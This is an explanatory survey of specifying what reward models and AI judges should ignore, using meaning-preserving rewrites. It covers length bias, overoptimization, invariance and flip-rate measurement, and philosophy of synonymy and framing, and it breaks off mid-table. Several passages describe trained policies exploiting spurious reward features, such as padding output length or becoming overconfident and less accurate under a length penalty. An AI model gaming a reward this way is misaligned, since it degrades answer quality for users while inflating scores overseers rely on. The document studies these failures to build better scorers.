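# Specifying what a reward should ignore through meaning-preserving text transformations

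## What does it mean for a reward to ignore something?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to score, compare or classify responses, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Developers use both to train and evaluate chatbots and other language models. The outputs of both shift with features of the wording that have no bearing on quality, such as length, bold type or a cheerful tone.

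In one remedy, the developer lists changes to a text, such as a paraphrase, a new layout or new variable names in a program, and requires the score, ranking or verdict to stay the same under each of them. This property is called invariance. A reward "ignores" something, in this sense, when its output does not depend on it.

### Reward models and AI judges

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A developer collects prompts, generates two responses to each, and has people (or another language model) pick the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out the usual way to turn the picks into scores. It is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every response $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$ and that the probability of someone preferring $i$ to $j$ is

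$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{e^{z}}{1 + e^{z}}.$$

If one response scores 2.0 and the other 1.0, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to lower the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people preferred the first response and 1.31 if they preferred the second. The formula doesn't include the reason for the preference, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses helps lower the loss.

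An AI judge needs only a prompt, not this kind of training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three arrangements, in which the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades an answer using a reference solution. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. More recently, developers have begun to write a separate rubric for each training prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and the rubric has one item that requires exactly five artifacts and another that requires clear organization.

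All kinds of scorers are used for the same few purposes. In evaluation, they rank finished models. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model generates $n$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) generates responses, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rated responses more likely.

### How length gets into a reward

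Length is the best-studied example of what goes wrong. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) measured how often the longer response was preferred in three sets of preference data. The share was 55.7% in human judgments of answers to web questions, 59.6% in upvotes on technical questions, and 63.1% in a synthetic set of conversations. This preference for length was mild, but it was much stronger in the reward models trained on the data. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

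They attribute this to length being easy to learn. When they tracked individual pairs through training, the reward model stayed nearly undecided on most of them. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer response. Removing the tilt from the data did not reliably fix this. On the synthetic set, the correlation fell only to 0.62. On the web questions, it disappeared, but so did most of the model's accuracy.

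Length here is a spurious attribute, meaning a feature of a text that predicts preference in the data but should not affect the reward. Such surface cues "genuinely predict the chosen response" (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026), but relying on them causes errors when the pattern doesn't hold. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) give the example of a training set in which the chosen responses mostly agree with the user. A reward model can learn to reward agreement, and will then misrank a pair in which the better response tells the user that they are mistaken. Ye, Zheng and Zhang compare this to image classifiers that rely on the background of a photograph to identify the object in it.

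*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines spurious features relative to a fixed list of measurable features. A feature on the list is spurious if, given the prompt and the values of all the other features, its own value makes no difference to the expected true reward. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on what else is on the list. Longer answers often contain more information, so length may look relevant until the list includes some measure of information.

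Newer reward models depend less on length, but they still depend on it to some extent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27 for two of them on RewardBench 2, a standard test set. It uses rank correlation across the whole set, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2023. In the data behind *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic training set, the correlation was 0.31, and the chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest of five candidates was chosen on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

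A modest bias in a scorer matters more once a policy is trained to maximize the score. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on the web-question reward, its average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an output was to a target length. In simulated human comparisons, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. This result still reflects poorly on the reward model, although the researchers acknowledge that the simulated judges may also have favored longer outputs.

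Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the general effect. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the proxies. The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants to fit. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

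Picking the response with the highest score means picking partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. In the simplest model, the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward has three times the variance of the noise, each extra point of proxy score brings three quarters of a point of true reward on average. This model predicts smaller gains but never a decline, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have a further cause. One plausible cause is a systematic error, such as scoring longer responses higher, since a policy can keep producing longer text indefinitely.

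The gain from optimizing a reward grows slowly with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power. This makes it attractive to specify directly what a scorer would otherwise have to learn from comparisons, for example that two wordings of an answer deserve the same score.

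### The invariance requirement

Write $R(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $T$ be a transformation that turns a prompt and response into a rewritten prompt and response. The requirement is

$$R(x, y) = R(T(x, y))$$

for every prompt and response in some stated range. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, a test set of rewritten inputs for reward models, use "approximately equal" instead, which is more realistic for a neural network.

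The requirement can be tested without knowing the correct score. If two texts deserve the same score and receive different ones, at least one of the scores is wrong. Passing the test does not show that the scores are correct, though, because a scorer that gives every text a zero satisfies every invariance. The test is therefore only useful alongside a test of accuracy.

The idea is older than reward models. People who train image classifiers have long added shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of each picture under the original label, because a mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat. The choice of transformation depends on the task, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down should get a different label. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues applied a similar approach to language systems with CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. Its invariance tests make edits that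 should not matter, such as adding a random web address to a tweet, and count how often the prediction changes. It also has directional tests, where the edit should move the prediction a particular way.

### Equal scores, equal rankings, equal verdicts

Requiring exactly equal scores before and after a transformation is often too strict. Wu and colleagues point out that putting a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a lower score. They therefore mostly test ranking invariance, which means that the better of two responses should still score higher after both are rewritten in the same way.

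Take a prompt from their test set, which asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The scores here are invented.

| | "Dolphin and shark." | "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 3.1 | 1.9 | 77% |
| Both in quotation marks | 1.7 | 1.5 | 55% |

Both scores changed but the ranking held, so the reward would pass a ranking test. But the margin between the responses shrank from 1.2 to 0.2, which affects training. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair and still produce different policies, because the standard training objective depends on the size of the scores. Its ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. With $\beta = 1$,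 the scores for the plain text multiply the odds of the first response over the second by 3.3, while the scores for the text in quotation marks multiply them by only 1.2.

Ranking invariance has another weakness. In the table, the plain version of the worse response scores 1.9, while the better response in quotation marks scores only 1.7. Best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning routinely compare responses in mixed formats, so a scorer can pass a ranking test and still reward a policy more for dropping its quotation marks than for improving its answer.

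Equal verdicts are a separate requirement, and the natural one for AI judges, which often output a category such as "A is better" or "criterion met". If a judge passed every response scoring above 2.0, the better response would pass when plain and fail in quotation marks, even though its rank stayed the same. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite. Judges also vary when they receive the identical input twice, and this variation, known as jitter, should be removed from the comparison. *JudgeSense* (2026) does this by using each judge's agreement with itself on identical inputs as the baseline. Across 25 judges, rewording the request still lowered agreement on all four of the paper's tasks.

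### Where to rewrite, and how

A rewrite can act on the prompt, the response or, for an AI judge, the rubric.

The response matters most in training because it is the only part of the reward's input that the policy controls. When the prompt is reworded, it is more sensible to require equal margins between the scores of different responses than to require equal scores. Preference data compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. If rewording a prompt adds 4 points to every response's score, the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the ideal policy stay the same.

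The newest work varies the rubric. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares an original rubric with one that lists the criteria in reverse order and one that paraphrases them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, used pairs of criteria for emotional-support conversations that are supposed to mean the same thing. One version states a requirement and the other negates its absence, or one uses a condition and the other an exception. Six low-cost models changed their verdict between the two versions in 11–15% of cases, depending on the kind of pair and on whether the rubric was in Korean or English. Some flips may reflect pairs that are not quite equivalent, because a language model drafted the criteria and no person reviewed them before the experiment. One flip looks like a plain error, though. The rule was that "the counselor does not finish the final turn without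 summarizing", and the judge wrote that the counselor had summarized but returned the verdict "violated".

The main kinds of rewrite appear below. The back-translation and style examples are illustrations, and the others follow Wu and colleagues.

| Kind of rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Template that adds empty text | Append "and true is true" five times |
| Typos | "ocean" becomes "pcean", "sharks" becomes "syarks" |
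| Reformatting | Move a final answer from a box to a line under the heading "Answer" |
| Paraphrase | "live in the ocean" becomes "inhabit the sea" |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | "They put off the meeting" becomes "They postponed the meeting" |
| Style rewrite | "Sure! Happy to help! It's Paris!" becomes "It is Paris." |
| Code renaming | `[x for x in values]` becomes `[A for A in values]` |

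The templates, the typos and the renamed code can come from simple rules that anyone can inspect. Paraphrases and style rewrites normally come from a language model, which may change more than instructed.

### Naming an attribute or naming a rewrite

There are two ways to specify what a scorer should ignore. One is to name an attribute, such as length. The other is to name a transformation and require that a text get the same score before and after it.

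Attributes are easy to state and often easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four of them by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. But "ignore length" does not specify which two texts to compare. Lengthening an answer always changes something else too, because the extra words add detail, repeat a point or hedge, and the instruction does not specify which of these the scorer should disregard.

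A penalty also covers only the attribute it targets. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for every token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushed the policy from one spurious attribute to another.

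A named transformation does specify which texts to compare. Zheng and colleagues used both approaches. In their standard prompt for comparing two answers, they named an attribute by telling the judge not to let length influence its evaluation. They also took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original one. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Strictly, this is a directional test, since repetition makes an answer slightly worse. The models are old, but the test still illustrates how precise a transformation can be.

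This precision limits coverage, since a scorer could pass the repeated-list test and still favor long introductions. A paraphrase usually changes length, vocabulary and tone together, so when a scorer fails on one, we can't tell which attribute was responsible. Ye and colleagues try to combine the approaches by treating operations such as lengthening a response or changing its tone as a symmetry group, which in mathematics is a set of reversible changes that leave some property intact.

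The most serious gap in naming a transformation is that the name doesn't establish whether the rewritten text deserves the same score. For renamed variables, a developer can run both programs and compare the results. Paraphrases have no equivalent check, so someone has to decide whether "inhabit the sea" means the same thing as "live in the ocean".

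## Can the wording of a text change while its meaning stays the same?

"Inhabit the sea" and "live in the ocean" differ in meaning, because a sturgeon in the Caspian lives in a sea but not in an ocean. "Inhabit" is also more formal than "live in". Neither difference matters much in a quiz answer about sharks, though a zoology examiner might object to replacing "ocean" with "sea".

Philosophers and linguists have worked on this question since the 1890s. They largely agree that "meaning" covers several things, and that a change of wording can change one without changing the others. They disagree about whether any two different expressions ever match in all of them.

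### What a rewrite can keep or change

The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. Dras's *Reluctant Paraphrase* proposes software that edits text to fit a length limit. The paper treats a sentence's truth conditions as a set of possible worlds, and counts two sentences as paraphrases if one sentence's set contains the other's. "There was a girl in the corner" is true in every world where "There was a girl standing in the corner" is true, and also in worlds where she is sitting or dancing. So a paraphrase in this sense can lose information.

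A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, and it normally remains when the sentence is negated. Whether you say that Ann quit smoking or that she didn't, you presuppose that she used to smoke. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, as when "some of the guests left" conveys that others stayed. Connotation is the attitude a word carries, and register is its level of formality. Emphasis marks which part of the sentence the speaker presents as news. Speakers also express more or less confidence in what they say.

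The table takes the sentence "The police officer stopped the car" through five rewrites.

| Rewrite | Truth conditions | Presupposition | Implicature | Connotation or register | Emphasis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cop stopped the car." | same | same | same | changed | same | same |
| "It was the police officer who stopped the car." | same | changed | same | same | changed | same |
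| "The police officer caused the car to stop." | same | same | changed | slightly changed | same | same |
| "The police officer stopped the car, I think." | same | same | same | same | same | changed |
| "The police officer stopped the vehicle." | changed | same | same | changed | same | same |

The version with "it was" presupposes that somebody stopped the car. It also has a narrower use, which Dras measures by the questions a sentence can answer. This version answers only "Who stopped the car?", while the original also answers "What did the police officer do?" and "What happened?" "Caused the car to stop" suggests that the officer stopped it in an unusual way, perhaps by running into the road. "Vehicle" is less specific than "car" because it could also refer to a truck.

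Some of these entries are debatable. On one view, adding "I think" turns a sentence into a claim about the speaker's own mind, which would change its truth conditions too. Theorists also draw the boundaries differently. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, asks whether some information that psychologists treat as inferred from a speaker's choice of words is really part of what the words mean. Still, on the usual analysis, four of the five rewrites keep the truth conditions, so someone who checked only truth conditions would miss every other change.

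### Arguments against exact synonymy

In *Sense and Reference*, the German logician Gottlob Frege observed that $a = a$ and $a = b$ can differ in cognitive value even when both are true. Nobody learns anything from hearing that today's sun is today's sun, but it was a major discovery that today's sun is the same one as yesterday's. Frege concluded that an expression has both a reference, the object it stands for, and a sense, the way it presents that object. Two expressions for the same thing can therefore differ in meaning.

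Frege thought that the wording of a sentence could change while its sense stayed the same. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, collects the examples. Frege held that "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought and differ only in what he called colouring. The choice between "walk", "stroll" and "saunter" is also a matter of colouring, as is the choice between active and passive. A speaker who says "but" instead of "and" hints at a contrast without asserting one.

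Reports of belief pose a problem for this account. Frege held that expressions with the same sense can replace each other in such a report without affecting its truth. Yet Tom may believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are adorable. As Sander notes, Frege seems to have to give up either the substitution rule or the claim that "dog" and "cur" share a sense.

Michael Dummett, an influential interpreter of Frege, took colouring to consist of private mental images. If that were right, nobody could establish that a rewrite had kept a text's colouring. Sander replies that the passages behind this reading mostly concern poetry, and that common usage separates "cur" from "dog". Sander's account seems better for ordinary words, since any competent speaker knows that "cur" is an insult.

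The philosopher W. V. Quine went further and questioned whether the notion of synonymy is clear at all. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he attacked the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on facts. "No bachelor is married" is supposed to be analytic because replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns it into a truth of logic. This explanation depends on synonymy, so Quine looked for an independent account of synonymy.

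Dictionaries don't explain what synonymy is, because lexicographers only report synonymies that already exist in usage. A more promising idea is that two expressions are synonymous if either can replace the other in any sentence without changing its truth value (leaving aside quotations, such as "'Bachelor' has eight letters"). In a language without words like "necessarily", this test is too weak. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would pass if they apply to exactly the same animals, even though they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" fixes this, because "Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried men" is true while "Necessarily, all creatures with hearts are creatures with kidneys" is false. But "necessarily", used this way, just means that the statement is analytic. The test is therefore circular, because analyticity was itself explained in terms of synonymy.

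Quine made one exception to his doubts about synonymy, for cases where someone introduces a new expression purely as an abbreviation of an old one. The two are then synonymous because that person made them so. Renaming a variable throughout a program comes close to this case, but very little ordinary paraphrase does.

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people grasp the distinction well enough before any philosopher defines it. Nelson Goodman had denied having any such grasp. In a 1947 letter from his correspondence with Quine on the question, he wrote that he could not say whether a given sentence was analytic "because I haven't even implicit criteria" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry). It is hard to accept that this is true of most speakers, who agree on whether many pairs of sentences mean the same thing. But their agreement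 supports only a rough notion of sameness of meaning, and Quine was criticizing a precise one.

Goodman's own account, in "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949), implies that no two different expressions are synonymous. He wanted to define sameness of meaning using only the things that words apply to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" pose a problem because both apply to nothing. Goodman pointed out that "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" apply to different pictures, so for synonymy he required two terms to match both in what they apply to and in what all their compounds apply to.

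No pair of terms can meet this requirement. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but, Goodman argued, not an unmarried-man-description, so "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ in one of their compounds. Anyone can construct a similar phrase for any two terms. Goodman accepted this result and proposed that likeness of meaning comes in degrees. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are very alike because only contrived compounds like this one separate them.

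*A reconception of meaning* rejects this proof, arguing that it amounts to testing words inside quotation marks, which Goodman had officially ruled out. The paper's alternative also makes synonymy a matter of degree, but ties it to context. Two expressions are synonymous to the extent that they can replace each other in the pertinent contexts. This is useful in practice because someone can specify those contexts in advance.

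Benson Mates raised another difficulty in 1950, in what Durand and Rattan (2022) describe as a passing remark. Take "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days", and consider two sentences:

1. Whoever believes that the strike lasted a fortnight believes that it lasted a fortnight.
2. Whoever believes that the strike lasted a fortnight believes that it lasted a period of fourteen days.

Nobody doubts the first sentence, but somebody might doubt the second, perhaps because they have met people who are unsure how long a fortnight is. So "Nobody doubts that..." is true when completed with the first sentence and false when completed with the second. Since only the substituted phrase differs, "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" seem not to be synonymous. The same argument applies to any two expressions that someone might doubt mean the same thing.

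The logician Alonzo Church answered in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* reconstructs his reply. Church first translates both sentences into a language that has only one expression for the period. The translations are identical, which suggests that the English sentences meant the same thing. He then argues that the doubter is really unsure whether everyone who satisfies one English phrase also satisfies the other, which is a doubt about English words rather than about the strike.

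Durand and Rattan list later treatments of the puzzle by Hilary Putnam, Wilfrid Sellars, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke, among others, and it remains open. Even if Mates was right, his test has little practical use, because almost every pair of expressions fails it, so it cannot separate good paraphrases from bad ones.

### Quasi-paraphrases and near-synonyms

Linguists who study paraphrase mostly treat it as approximate sameness of meaning. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, define a quasi-paraphrase as a sentence or phrase that conveys "approximately the same meaning using different words". Their example is a school's statement that its buses seat 40 students each. They count "accommodate 40 students" as a quasi-paraphrase, along with "cram in 40 students", which adds a criticism, and "might accommodate", which weakens the claim.

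They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changing a verb's voice or replacing a part with the whole. To test 24 of them, they applied each to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. For the remaining operation, which relies on world knowledge, they used ten existing pairs. The table gives the average share that the two annotators accepted.

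| Operation | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a verb into a noun | "interrogated the suspects" / "subjected the suspects to an interrogation" | 100% |
| Synonym | "bought" / "acquired" | 95% |
| Active to passive | "Pat loves Chris" / "Chris is loved by Pat" | 85% |
| Modality | "must buy" / "bought" | 80% |
| Tense | "loved" / "loves" | 70% |
| Implication | "is in talks to buy" / "bought" | 70% |
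| Operator for device | "the pilot took off" / "the plane took off" | 30% |

These figures are rough because they rest on only ten sentences per operation. The annotators' agreement was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The examples for modality and implication show how loose the notion of paraphrase is. An investor who read that Google "bought" a company when Google was only "in talks to buy" it could lose a lot of money. Bhagat and Hovy conclude that the usefulness of a paraphrase probably depends on the application.

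Philip Edmonds and Graeme Hirst studied the same problem for single words in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (2002). "Error", "mistake", "blunder" and "slip" all refer to something done wrong, but "blunder" also suggests stupidity and "slip" makes the matter sound minor. Edmonds and Hirst proposed that a computer should store such near-synonyms as a cluster around one coarse concept, and record separately how each word differs from the others in finer detail, attitude and style. On this model, "error" and "blunder" share a coarse meaning, and whether a writer may swap them depends on how much of the finer meaning the task requires.

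Whether replacing a word preserves meaning also depends on the surrounding sentence. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of replacing "chihuahua" with "dog". An owner who says "my dog is sick" instead of "my chihuahua is sick" loses very little. But the same replacement changes the meaning of a statement that someone dislikes chihuahuas, because that person may be fond of dogs in general. A list of approved synonyms can't settle such cases, because the same two words are swapped in both sentences.

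### Implicatures that depend on the wording

In his 1967 lectures, Grice explained how speakers convey more than they say. He proposed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by following a set of maxims. Speakers should give enough information, say only what they have evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an explanation that would make the remark cooperative. If a professor's letter of recommendation for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance, the reader infers that the professor has nothing good to say about the candidate's philosophy.

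Most implicatures of this kind survive paraphrase, a property Grice called nondetachability. They depend on what the writer said rather than on the particular words, so the professor could write "punctual" and "fluent" instead and the letter would be just as damning.

But Grice made an exception for implicatures that come from the maxim of manner, which calls for being clear, brief and orderly. If a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score of a song", the reader concludes that the performance was awful, because the reviewer could have written "sang". Replacing the long phrase with "sang" removes the criticism but hardly changes the literal claim. Similarly, "caused the car to stop" suggests that the car was stopped in an unusual way, because the writer could have used "stopped the car". Word order can matter too. "They married and had a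 child" suggests a different order of events from "They had a child and married", at least to a listener who expects an orderly account.

Grice classed the extra meaning of words like "but" and "therefore" separately, as conventional implicature, because it belongs to the word and needs no reasoning about the speaker. Substituting "and" also removes this extra meaning. Many scholars regard Frege's colouring as an early version of this idea, though Sander argues that the two differ.

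Making a text plainer and shorter tends to remove manner implicatures, because it removes the odd wording that gave rise to them. Sometimes this is harmless, since a clumsy writer may have implied nothing by the odd wording. The reader of the original text has to judge whether the wording was deliberate.

### When equivalent descriptions lead to different decisions

Psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether people should respond in the same way to two descriptions of the same facts. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), participants chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants read that one program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The rest read that 400 people would die under the first program, while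 the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most people preferred the certain program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman held that any theory of rational choice must include description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision. They regarded violations of this principle as errors, and considered it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. The requirement that a scorer ignore paraphrase has the same form, with scores in place of decisions.

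The principle depends on what "equivalent" means. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence, where each description entails the other, is the wrong standard. A listener learns both the facts and how the speaker chose to describe them. If speakers choose differently in different circumstances, the choice is evidence about the circumstances. Descriptions are "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

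The argument is a simple application of probability theory. Let $C$ be some background condition, and suppose that speakers are more likely to use description $A$, rather than its equivalent $B$, when $C$ holds:

$$P(\text{says } A \mid C) > P(\text{says } A \mid \text{not } C).$$

Then, by Bayes' rule, a listener who hears $A$ should give $C$ a higher probability than one who hears $B$.

Several experiments tested whether speakers behave this way. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe one in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had one with five black sides and one white. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants described the result by how many rolls came up black if black was the rare color on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common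 color.

These figures imply that the choice between two logically equivalent reports leaks a sizable amount of information. Suppose a listener initially considers the two dice equally likely, and that everyone who didn't report the blacks reported the whites. A listener who hears "black three times out of six" should raise the probability that black was the rare color from 50% to $0.83/(0.83+0.36)$, or about 70%. A listener who hears "white three times out of six" should lower it from 50% to about 21%.

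Listeners pick up on such cues. In another experiment, participants had one full glass of water and one empty glass. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. The same held for quarters and three-quarters, and a questionnaire showed that participants had not guessed the study's purpose.

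Wording can also reveal a speaker's attitude. Earlier research had found that people gave a larger budget to a research team described as having succeeded in 30 of 50 projects than to one described as having failed in 20 of 50. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same success rate, and describe its record to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to report the team's successes if they had read about the brilliant team. So a supervisor who gives a larger budget to the team with "30 successes" may be responding sensibly to an implicit recommendation.

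The case is weaker for the disease problem. Participants who preferred the certain program described it in terms of lives saved 81% of the time, compared with 48% for those who preferred the gamble. But participants mostly described the gamble by both its good and bad outcomes, whereas the original problem describes both options positively or both negatively. Nobody has yet shown that describing both options the same way carries information that would justify the shift in choices. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) concede this point in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. They argue instead that a person may have no settled preference between the two programs, in which case neither choice is a mistake.

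Bart Geurts disputed the equivalence on linguistic grounds. If the two descriptions of the certain program were synonymous, adding "It's good that" to the start of each would give two sentences with the same meaning. Instead, one means that 200 rescues are good and the other that 400 deaths are good. This is essentially the substitution test again, and it still leaves open whether the difference should matter to the decision. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that it does unless the descriptions also convey different information.

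Kahneman later proposed that the people making a decision should consider both versions and judge for themselves whether the difference justifies different choices. He and Tversky believed that people who see the two side by side want to be consistent. The evidence for this is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice to say "80% cured" or "20% remain sick". Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest, and hearing arguments for either side made no significant difference. In another experiment, 45% of participants rated "85% lean" beef and "15% fat" beef differently. On an 11-point scale, they rated the reasonableness of responding differently at 6.4 on average, compared with 3.3 among those who had rated the beef the same. The researchers caution that such results may depend on how they worded the arguments.

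Sensitivity to wording can also mislead. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a report on research showing that girls and boys perform equally well at math. Some read that girls do as well as boys, and others that boys do as well as girls. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who did not later cite these sentences as influential, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, and 35% did after reading the reverse. In this phrasing, the group named second is the standard. A listener may be right to infer that a speaker sees boys as the standard, but the speaker's view is poor evidence about mathematical ability, especially when the report describes equal results.

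### Equivalence for a stated purpose

The claim that a rewrite is "meaning-preserving" can be defended if it means that nothing relevant to a stated purpose has changed. The stronger claim, that nothing about the meaning has changed, is hard to defend. Information equivalence is already relative to a purpose, because it concerns only inferences that bear on a particular decision. So is the idea of testing synonyms in pertinent contexts.

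A scorer should give a response the score it deserves on a particular task, so which rewrites count as equivalent depends on the task. If the task is to name the capital of France, only the truth conditions and perhaps the expressed confidence matter, and many rewrites are equivalent. For a letter of condolence, the scorer should also assess connotation. A summary of a medical trial falls in between. Its register may not matter, but changing "may reduce" to "reduces" alters the claim.

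Even when the purpose is stated, small differences that are each acceptable can add up over a series of rewrites, and people may disagree about what a task requires. How often a rewriting method meets the standard has to be measured.

A doctor's choice to say "15% die" rather than "85% survive" is evidence about how the doctor sees the treatment. If a program rewrites the text and picks between the two at random, the choice isn't evidence of anything, but a reader who doesn't know about the program will still draw the usual inference. A scorer given only the finished text is in the same position. The two versions deserve the same score as answers to "What is the survival rate?", but they may deserve different scores as answers to "Should I be worried about this treatment?"

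## How is a rewrite checked for preserved meaning?

A developer who tests a scorer with rewrites needs to know how many of them are invalid. A rewrite is invalid if it changes the correct answer or the deserved score, and the share of invalid rewrites is called drift.

### What invalid rewrites do to a flip rate

Suppose a developer runs an AI judge on 1,000 answers and one rewrite of each, and 50 of the rewrites change the correct verdict. A judge that never makes a mistake will change its verdict in exactly those 50 cases, so its flip rate will be 5%.

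In general, let $d$ be the drift, $f$ the flip rate on valid rewrites and $g$ the flip rate on invalid ones. The measured flip rate is

$$F = (1-d)f + dg.$$

The developer wants $f$ to be low and $g$ to be high, but $F$ combines them. For example, two hypothetical judges check the same 1,000 rewrites.

| | Flips on 950 valid rewrites | Flips on 50 invalid rewrites | Measured flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
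| Judge A | 19 (2%) | 45 (90%) | 6.4% |
| Judge B | 38 (4%) | 15 (30%) | 5.3% |

Judge B looks steadier, but it is twice as sensitive to harmless rewording and misses most of the real changes. Subtracting the drift from the flip rate does not fix this, because the subtraction assumes the judge responds to every invalid rewrite. If the developer knows only that $d$ is 5% and $F$ is 6.4%, $f$ could be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.7%.

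The rate of meaning drift is usually estimated from a small sample. If people read 100 rewrites and find five bad ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Bad rewrites are more likely to affect comparisons, since each involves two responses. If each response has an independent 5% chance of a bad rewrite, almost 10% of pairs contain at least one.

People can save work by reading only the rewrites that caused a flip. For Judge A, they would read 64 rewrites instead of 1,000 and find that 45 of the flips happened because the rewrite changed the meaning. But this approach can't reveal Judge B's main problem, which is not flipping when it should have.

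For some material, a program can determine exactly whether a rewrite preserves meaning, for example by checking whether two texts describe the same graph. Rewrites of ordinary prose need one of the checks below.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
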